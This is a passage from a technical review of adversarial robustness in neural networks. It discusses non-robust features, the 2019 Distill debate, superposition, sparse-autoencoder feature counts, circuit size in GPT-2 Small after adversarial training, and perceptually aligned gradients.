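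A stronger attack lowers the figures only slightly if the norm stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured 18.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Data augmentation made a larger difference. Without random flips and crops, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 19.5% to 8.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 77.8%.

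### Learning from images with the wrong label

The first experiment shows that a dataset can make models more or less fragile. Ilyas and colleagues' second experiment tests whether the fragile patterns are enough to classify images on their own:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class on the list (so dogs become frogs, frogs become horses, and the last class wraps around to the first).
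3. Run 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make the network classify the image as the target.
4. Save the altered image with the target as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

The altered images look almost identical to the originals, so to a person the new training set is a collection of mislabelled pictures. The new networks still learned to classify ordinary ones:

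| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(The ℓ2 budget for Restricted ImageNet was 3.)

The last row is the most informative. In that training set, pictures of dogs are labeled "frog" and pictures of frogs are labeled "horse". A network that learned from the visible animal would classify ordinary frogs as horses, while one that learned from the perturbations would classify them as frogs, provided that the perturbations contain patterns that real frog pictures also have. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next class only 16.2%.

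When the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, and the new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time. A perturbation of 0.5 rarely changes a robust network's prediction, so it adds little that predicts the new label, and the new network learns from the visible animal instead.

Attacks on one network often work on others, as they should if different networks learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images, made by attacking a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. Five architectures are a small sample, but the correlation matches what their account predicts.

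### Could visible patterns leak in?

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments in August 2019. The original team answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), concerns the random-target experiment. Suppose that a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, its correlation with the label is zero. If the attack nudges the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label, the correlation becomes 0.1, and a network can learn from that even though the feature is robust. If every label is swapped instead, the correlation starts at −1 and the nudge raises it only to −0.9, so the feature is still associated with the opposite class.

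Goh measured the leak with ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier. A model that used only those features got 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images right after training on the random-target set, against 10% for guessing. After training on the next-class set it got 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The first number is a lower bound, since a deep network might find more leakage. (Goh compares it with a total of 88%, apparently Ilyas and colleagues' figure for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.)

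Engstrom and colleagues agree about the leak and cite it as one reason they made the next-class set. The 43.7% is therefore much better evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3%.

### Adversarial examples without features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that contain almost nothing for a new network to learn. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may work partly by making the picture bluer, since aeroplanes usually have sky behind them. Nakkiran's attack has to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, keep giving the original label. It minimizes:

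L(f, x′, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

Here f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. A pattern that really occurs in pictures of aeroplanes would affect those networks too, so the second term makes the attack less likely to use it.

Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack. The table's second and third columns show how often the attack produced the target class. The last two show how a network trained on the altered images classified ordinary test images.

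| Attack | Network under attack | New network | Correct label after training | Next class after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fooled the network they targeted nearly every time but rarely fooled a new one. A network trained on the attack images and their wrong labels learned to assign those labels to the objects visible in the images. So some perturbations within the same budget exploit a quirk of one network rather than a useful pattern in the data.

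Nakkiran also constructed a problem whose data have no fragile direction. Every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. An ℓ∞ change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer for almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network.

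Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to rule out faults of this kind. They claim that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, so fixing every fault would not remove those examples. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to new networks and that new networks learn nothing useful from them, which fits the link they had proposed between the two properties.

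In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues also say that networks trained on the next-class set follow the non-robust patterns more than the visible ones, citing the 43.7% against 16.2%. This claim is less well supported, because the result depends on the attack. With ordinary PGD at 8/255, Nakkiran's network followed the visible object more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

### Learning from another model's mistakes

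In another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unperturbed images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalized to the original test set.

Engstrom and colleagues explain how this could happen. Suppose that a fairly accurate model associates green backgrounds with frogs and mistakes a horse in a field for one. A second model trained on such mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which often helps on real pictures. They regard their own experiment as the same process, in which the new model acquires the old one's features through its errors. It works on real test images only if those features are useful. Still, a green field is plainly visible, so learning from labels that look wrong doesn't by itself prove that the patterns are invisible. The evidence for that is the small budget. (Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial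 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation, based on interference between features that share a layer's dimensions.)

The formal definition also has problems. Goh combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that is unrelated to the label. The combination predicts the label because of the first feature, and an attacker can reverse its prediction by changing the second. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although it contains no fragile pattern that predicts the label. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because every dataset has useful, non-robust features. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same values on all the data and differs only on other inputs.

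Ilyas and colleagues accept Goh's point but argue that their experiment is stricter than their definition. If ordinary networks used only mixtures, an attack would reverse the useless part and leave the useful part still indicating the original class. A network trained on the next-class images would then learn to give the visible animals the wrong labels and fail on ordinary test images, as happened with Nakkiran's attacks.

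### Other ways of learning

Li and colleagues ask whether non-robust features are useful in a broader sense. If someone puts the same meaningless mark on every training picture of a dog, a classifier will learn to associate the mark with dogs, but nobody would call it a real feature of dogs. They therefore test whether non-robust features also help methods that learn from images without labels:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image;
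- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches;
- diffusion, which trains it to remove added noise.

After training, a linear classifier predicts the labels from each network's internal outputs. Li and colleagues divide its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.79 for images matched to a robust network and 0.31 for images matched to an ordinary one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, images matched to an ordinary network had a ratio of 0.65 with supervised training, 0.07 with contrastive learning and 0.14 with diffusion.

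Contrastive learning has non-robust features of its own. When Li and colleagues made non-robust images from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy with them and a supervised one only 18.7%. Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between learning methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method.

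This is good evidence that networks don't all learn the same fragile patterns, a possibility Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for in 2019, but weaker evidence that the patterns aren't real. In Li and colleagues' non-robust CIFAR-10 images, the visible content is unrelated to the label, and only a change of at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm carries information about it. Training without labels does little to make a network encode such a small change. Unlike a planted mark, these patterns also improve accuracy on unaltered natural images.

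Li and colleagues found a more serious limit when they tested robustness. Networks trained by other methods on the images matched to a robust network had almost no robustness at 4/255, with accuracy under AutoAttack as low as 0.2%. Removing non-robust features from the data, at least by this procedure, doesn't replace adversarial training.

### The accuracy that robust models give up

If fragile patterns predict the label, a model that avoids them should lose accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues calculate how this happens in a simple problem, where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points and both clouds have the same spread. An ordinary classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training under an ℓ2 budget learns the same means but replaces each true variance v with a larger one:

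v/2 + c + √(c·v + v²/4)

The constant c rises with the budget. For two coordinates with equal means but variances of 1 and 0.01, the ordinary classifier gives the second 100 times as much weight, although a small change in it can outweigh everything else. With c = 0.1, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137, and the second coordinate gets only about nine times the weight. In this problem, robust training gradually reduces a model's reliance on a fragile feature as the budget grows, rather than dropping the feature at some threshold.

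In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off on five datasets of small medical images, including X-rays, ultrasounds and tissue slides. They repeated the random-target experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to isolate non-robust features, then used TRADES at the same budget to train models that rely mainly on robust features. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate.

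Models trained only on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five sets. They reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from leakage of the kind Goh measured.

The robust models were 2 to 12 points less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, they kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy, while the ordinary models fell to almost zero. Mouton and colleagues also tested both kinds on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar corruptions. The differences were largest on PathMNIST and on OctMNIST, a set of retina scans:

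| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Robust, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Robust models did better than ordinary models on corrupted images in every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Training the ordinary models on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap, but Mouton and colleagues didn't try this. They also used only one type of network and only 32-by-32-pixel images.

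Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowered the robust models' clean accuracy slightly further on all five sets. The models trained only on non-robust features did a little better on some sets and clearly worse on others, but stayed well above chance. The researchers did not check whether a perturbation of 8/255 can change a specialist's diagnosis, so the further drop in accuracy could come from fragile patterns, label changes or both.

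### Robust does not mean human

The definition of a robust feature involves a label, a norm and a budget, but it doesn't require that people notice or use the feature. In the example at the start of this section, the average of the weak features is robust at a budget of 0.01, but nobody looking at 10,000 noisy numbers would notice that their average had moved by 0.03. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels is robust to a perturbation of 0.4, but people don't recognize an 8 by counting bright pixels.

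The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't imply that people can't understand it. At a perturbation budget large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, the strokes that distinguish the two digits are non-robust, and people use those strokes to tell the digits apart. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to people.

The experiments used an adversarially trained network to select which features to keep. The images made from its representation look more like their labels than the control images do, so some of the features it uses must be visible to people. But a recognizable picture can also contain robust patterns that people ignore, and none of these experiments tested which parts of the image people rely on.

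## How learned features change as the budget grows

A feature is non-robust once an attacker can reverse it within the budget, so a larger budget leaves a network fewer features to rely on. To study the remaining features, some researchers alter test images and see which changes a trained network tolerates. Others measure how the network's layers store information.

### Frequencies, textures and backgrounds

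Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies make up fine detail and noise. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one frequency at a time to test images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to low ones, so it did better on noisy pictures and worse on pictures with fog or reduced contrast. Mouton and colleagues measured overall gains on corrupted medical images, but performance could still have fallen on low-frequency corruptions like these.

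Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much networks rely on texture and shape. They repainted pictures in another style, which changes the texture but keeps the outlines, and pushed pixel values to extremes, which removes much of the texture but keeps the edges. Adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on both kinds of altered picture, but did worse than ordinary ones when Zhang and Zhu cut pictures into squares and shuffled them, which destroys the shape but keeps the local texture.

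*The Shape and Simplicity Biases of Adversarially Robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) confirmed the preference for shape in three ImageNet networks. Individual neurons in the robust networks responded to smoother patterns and fewer kinds of input, but they responded more often to colours and textures than to whole objects. So a network can rely on shape overall without having neurons that each detect a recognizable shape.

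In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained models on five benchmarks and found that these models also relied more on backgrounds than ordinary models did. This can help when objects appear against their usual backgrounds, but it hurts when the backgrounds change.

A linear model with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the object and the background both predict the label perfectly in training. An ℓ2 attack can shift the model's score by up to ε times the Euclidean length of its weight vector. That length is 1 if the model puts all its weight on the object, but only about 0.71 if it gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Robust training therefore favors using both features, and more strongly as ε grows. An ℓ∞ attack can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights,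 which is 1 either way, so using the background helps only if its signal is stronger than the object's. Moayeri and colleagues prove similar results for linear regression.

### Transfer to new tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested whether features learned through adversarial training help with other tasks. They trained ImageNet networks with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, then retrained either the last layer or the whole network on each of twelve other datasets. Robust networks usually transferred better than ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

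The best budget depended on the new task. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that tasks with finer distinctions need smaller budgets because their classes lie closer together. To test this, they shrank the other datasets' images to CIFAR size, which removes fine detail. Larger budgets then worked better for those datasets too.

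*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) also found an advantage for robust networks, especially when the new task had few examples. Neither result supports raising the budget indefinitely, because a network that has learned to ignore fine detail is at a disadvantage on any task where that detail defines the class.

### Superposition in a toy network

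One account of how the learned features change involves superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Gorton and Lewis used a version of that paper's simplest model to study adversarial training.

The network's input x is a list of 100 numbers, one for each feature. The network compresses the list to 20 numbers, h, and then tries to restore the original 100:

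h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and b is a learned adjustment to each output. Each feature has its own column in W, which gives its direction in the 20-dimensional layer. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another. The network stores no more features than it has dimensions if every feature appears in every input, but it can store more if each feature is usually zero, because features that share dimensions then rarely appear together.

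Features stored in overlapping directions interfere with each other. Suppose the network stores all 100 features in directions of length 1. Even with the best spacing, the typical overlap between two directions is about 0.2, so an input of 1 for one feature shifts another feature's output by about 0.2 up or down. On an ordinary input with five other features at 0.5, these shifts partly cancel and total about 0.2. A small negative b can suppress a shift of this size.

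An attacker can instead make the shifts add up. Changing each of the other 99 inputs by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves the target output by 99 × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 2. This leaves the target's own input unchanged, and the total change has an ℓ2 length of only about 1. If every feature had its own dimension, the same attack wouldn't move the target output.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, with features that ranged from always present to present 10% of the time. They attacked each network with changes a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Opposite features interfere little because activating one pushes the other's output below zero, and ReLU sets negative outputs to zero.

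They then trained new networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. To measure superposition, they divided the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions, which roughly gives the number of stored features per dimension. At a given level of sparsity, this training lowered the measure. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict, so how the features are arranged probably matters as well as how many there are.

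### Attacks that follow the interference

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy task whose true label can be recomputed after every attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then predicts the class.

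In this network, they could derive the best ℓ2 attack exactly. If w_j and w_k are the directions that the network uses to recognize classes j and k, and W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, the most effective change from j to k is:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The evidence for each class changes in proportion to the dot product of that class's direction and w_k − w_j. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, class 1 has direction (1, 0), class 2 has direction (0, 1), and an attack turns a 1 into a 2. If class 3 lies halfway between classes 1 and 2, at (0.71, 0.71), the attack does not change its evidence. If class 3 lies at (0.71, −0.71), the attack lowers its evidence by 1.41 for each unit it removes from class 1's evidence and adds to class 2's, so the largest change is to a class that is neither the original nor the target.

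Attacks found by PGD closely followed the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Every change that altered the prediction also altered the true label. Accuracy under attack fell as the network had to fit more classes into each dimension:

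| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that can't be the whole reason. A network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while one with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%.

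The same geometry may explain why some attacks work on several networks. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, separately trained networks learned different arrangements of features, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The networks learned nearly the same arrangement when the evidence followed a strong shared pattern, and 98% of attacks transferred.

For experiments on real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered it for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in other classes' scores was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only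 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. The two-dimensional network also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

Interference in the last layer can therefore explain much about attacks on a severely compressed network but little about attacks on a more normal one. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can compress a network without a deliberately narrow layer. In such networks, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the penalty increased. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they do not claim that it is necessary. They leave the effect of adversarial training on feature directions to future work.

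### Dropping weak features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space.

Elimadi used the same toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong and 70 weak. Each feature starts as a random number between 0 and 1, and small values are set to zero. Strong features are then multiplied by 6 and weak ones by 0.2. A feature counts as dropped if its vector in the trained network is shorter than 0.01.

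Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, where each feature was active about 10% of the time, ordinary training dropped none, so the network could represent the weak features that adversarial training removed.

This result is less surprising given the size of the budget. The attack could have a length of roughly 1 in these data, a tenth of the average input's length, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase any weak feature or create one that wasn't there. An active strong feature has a value of at least 4.7, well above the budget. And dropping a weak feature adds little to the squared error, at most 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a strong one.

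So the experiment shows what happens to features that are clearly within the attacker's reach, but not how the number of surviving features changes as the budget grows. The network also predicts no labels and only reconstructs the clean input, so a feature's strength, which is built into the data, serves as a proxy for its robustness. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the features in real classifiers.

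The finding also covers only four levels of sparsity. Elimadi left out levels of 0.7 and below, where both kinds of training dropped most features, and levels of 0.98 and above, where both kept them all. Within the chosen range, adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training even when all 100 had equal strength. Elimadi attributes some of this to interference, because the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the kept ones. This is weak evidence, since a dropped feature's direction has almost no length and so hardly affects the other features.

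In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue for a different mechanism, in which ordinary training gives each neuron a useful main pattern plus a small mixture of many others. The mixture has little effect on clean inputs, where few patterns appear at once, but an attacker can produce a large response by adding a small amount of every pattern in it. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves the main pattern.

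Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for a two-layer ReLU network on inputs that each combine a few hidden patterns, and illustrate it with experiments on CIFAR-10. They also prove that a linear classifier can't withstand attacks of the same size on this task. Purification makes each neuron more selective, but this isn't evidence that the network has dropped any features, because it can keep as many as before.

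### Counting features in trained networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained image network, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a long list of directions and approximates each of a layer's outputs by combining only a few of them. A direction is active for an input when the autoencoder uses it to approximate the layer's output for that input.

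Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the layer activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, since fewer overlapping features would be easier to separate.

Lower reconstruction error is only indirect evidence. It shows that a short list of directions describes the layer's outputs better, which could also happen if those outputs varied in fewer ways for some other reason. Gorton and Lewis considered this objection and say they know of no change unrelated to superposition that would have the same effect. (They call the networks ResNet-18s, but the layer widths they give, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.)

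They also tested whether attacks activate more features, as the interference account predicts. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 directions on average, images altered by the fast gradient sign method 128, and PGD images 351. The large increase under PGD fits the prediction, but part of it may have occurred because the autoencoder needs more directions to represent unusual inputs.

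Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features more directly. They calculate each direction's share of the autoencoder's total activity, pᵢ, and combine the shares into a number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions are equally active, F is 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means that features must share neurons. On toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount.

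They then trained networks with PGD at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If adversarial training always reduced superposition, F should have fallen everywhere. It fell in some networks and rose in others:

| Network and task | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Small networks, 2 classes | up to twice as many |
| Small networks, 3 classes | more at a budget of 0.1, fewer than at the start at 0.3 |
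| Small networks, 10 classes | up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | up to four times as many |

(The small networks classified MNIST digits or the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST.)

Whether networks gained or lost features depended on their capacity as well as the task. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features even with two classes, while networks with 512 neurons gained features even with ten. When Bereska and colleagues cut the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its usual width, the number of features in its deep layers no longer increased. They conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one with too little capacity has to give up some features.

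This account could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis. Sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes is demanding for a network of this size, so adversarial training might reduce the number of features there but increase it in a wide CIFAR-10 network. No one has tested this by applying both measures to the same networks.

The budgets are a bigger problem for the CIFAR-10 results. If 0.1 to 0.3 are ℓ∞ budgets for pixel values from 0 to 1, they run from about 25/255 to 77/255, or three to ten times the usual 8/255. In Shaeiri and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 33% at 32/255. The fourfold increase may therefore come from a network that has learned the task badly, and it is weak evidence about training at 8/255.

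A budget of 0.3 is standard on MNIST, but perturbations within it can turn at least a fifth of the digits into other digits. These label changes might contribute to the pattern with three classes, where the number of features increased at 0.1 and decreased at 0.3. At 0.1, a network could add features that separate the classes under attack, while at 0.3 training may also push it to ignore strokes that distinguish one digit from another. Bereska and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and their experiments don't test this possibility.

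The statistical summary from Bereska and colleagues also can't show whether the number of features rises and then falls, because they fitted a straight line to each network's counts at the four budgets. The fit combined measurements on clean and attacked images. Attacked images are perturbed more strongly as the budget grows, and Gorton and Lewis found that PGD images can activate far more directions than clean ones. Bereska and colleagues report that the gap between measurements on clean and attacked images was sometimes negligible and sometimes large.

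Another measure is how far an attack moves an image within the network's internal representation. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained small MNIST networks at five budgets, up to 32/255. At the largest budget, the fast gradient sign method moved images by 0.41 times the typical distance between two images in an ordinary network's representation, and by 0.21 times that distance in a network trained against the method. They also report that the network with the smallest loss of accuracy under its own attack had the largest movement, but that attack was much weaker than the others, so the comparison doesn't show that more robust networks have less stable representations. The attack was a version of an ℓ∞ attack that let few pixels change by the full budget, and at 8/255 its changes had an average ℓ2 length of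 0.16, compared with 0.67 for the fast gradient sign method.

### Smaller circuits in a language model

The calculations of a network with fewer features might still be hard to follow. To explain a particular behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connections within the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares circuit sizes before and after adversarial training in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

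All the models in the comparison started from the same trained GPT-2 Small and continued training on the same billion tokens (words or word fragments). One model trained normally, while the others also trained on attacked text, in which PGD shifted the embeddings within an ℓ2 budget, much as in the refusal experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues. The budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.10 times the average size of an embedding.

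The main task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. All the models got at least 99% of these right, so differences in accuracy can't explain differences in their circuits. The most robust model had 26% fewer active directions at the important words than the ordinary one (1,196 versus 1,612). An autoencoder also reconstructed the robust model's internal outputs with 2.65% less error.

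To measure the circuits, Elimadi ranked the network's 32,491 connections by estimated importance, then kept only the highest-ranked ones working normally and gave the rest the values they would have if the two names were swapped. A circuit is 90% faithful if it recovers 90% of the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. The table shows how many connections were needed to reach that level in the models that passed Elimadi's robustness checks and in the ordinary model.

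| Budget | Share of attacked text in the loss | 70% faithful | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.05 | half | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.075 | half | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.10 | a fifth | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.10 | half | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Reproducing 95% of the ordinary model's behaviour takes about half of its connections, compared with about 6% for the robust models. At 85% there is no difference, and at 70% the ordinary model sometimes needs fewer. A researcher who looked only at these lower thresholds could reasonably conclude that adversarial training had made the model no simpler, or even slightly more complicated.

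Doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.10 made no visible difference to circuit size when half of the loss came from attacked text. Smaller differences could exist, because circuit size was measured on a coarse grid in which each step is roughly double the last. However, as models became more robust, their internal outputs generally became easier to reconstruct and fewer directions were active.

Elimadi found the same result after training another pair of models on a different collection of web text. At 95%, the ordinary model needed 8,000 connections and the robust one 2,000. The robust model also had a smaller circuit for a second task, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt. But the robust model was worse at that task, scoring 0.44 against 0.67, and a weaker behaviour may need fewer connections. The strongest evidence therefore comes from one simple task in one small model.

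### Whether fewer features are easier to interpret

None of the studies of superposition or circuits asked people whether they could tell what a feature represents. Bereska and colleagues say their measure can't answer this. They point out that if robust networks were easier to interpret only because they had fewer features, adversarial training should always reduce the number of features, but it did not always do so. Elimadi's study of weak features also leaves open whether less superposition in real networks makes them easier to interpret.

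A smaller set of features can be easier to list but no easier to understand. An autoencoder may split one meaningful pattern into several directions or combine several patterns into one direction, so even the number of features depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder. A smaller circuit has fewer connections to inspect, but those connections may still carry signals that no one can describe.

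Some of the features that a network still learns at a large budget may also be the wrong ones for the task. An MNIST network that mainly counted bright pixels would be easy to understand, but it would miss changes that turn one digit into another.

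## Why robust models' gradients look meaningful

A classifier's input gradient has one number for each pixel value, measuring how fast the score for a class rises as that value increases. Researchers often draw these numbers as a picture, called a saliency map. For an ordinary network, the picture looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the maps of adversarially trained networks look much more like the input. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) shows saliency maps for a photograph of a dog. The dog is hard to find in a fragile network's map but easy to see in a more robust network's.

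Gradients that look meaningful to people are usually called perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use the name for several things. Some mean that the gradient highlights the parts of the image that matter to people. Others mean that changing an image along the gradient produces a picture of the chosen class.

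### Turning one class into another

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, compared what happens when the same procedure follows the gradients of different ImageNet networks:

1. Start with a photograph and choose a target class.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's score and change the image a little in that direction.
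3. If the total change now has an ℓ2 length above 40, shrink it to 40. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

With an ordinary network, the result is a grainy version of the original photograph, even though the network now classifies it as the target. With an adversarially trained network, the picture comes to resemble the target class. (Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, measured how strongly such images affect people.)

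The budget of 40 is far above the usual 3, and a change of 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a budget of 40 allows each value to change by about 26/255. A visible change of class is therefore possible at this budget whichever network supplies the gradient, but an ordinary network's gradient doesn't lead to one.

The features each network uses are part of the reason. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights. In Tsipras and colleagues' constructed problem, the fragile classifier gives weight to 10,000 noisy features, while the robust one gives weight to a single reliable feature. If ordinary image networks also rely on thousands of faint patterns, their gradients should look like a mixture of those patterns. This doesn't explain why the patterns a robust network still uses should look like the object.

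### Distance to the boundary in a linear model

Etmann and colleagues start with a classifier that multiplies an image x by a list of weights z, adds up the products and predicts a class from the sign of the total. The smallest change that reverses the prediction has the length

ρ(x) = |x · z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

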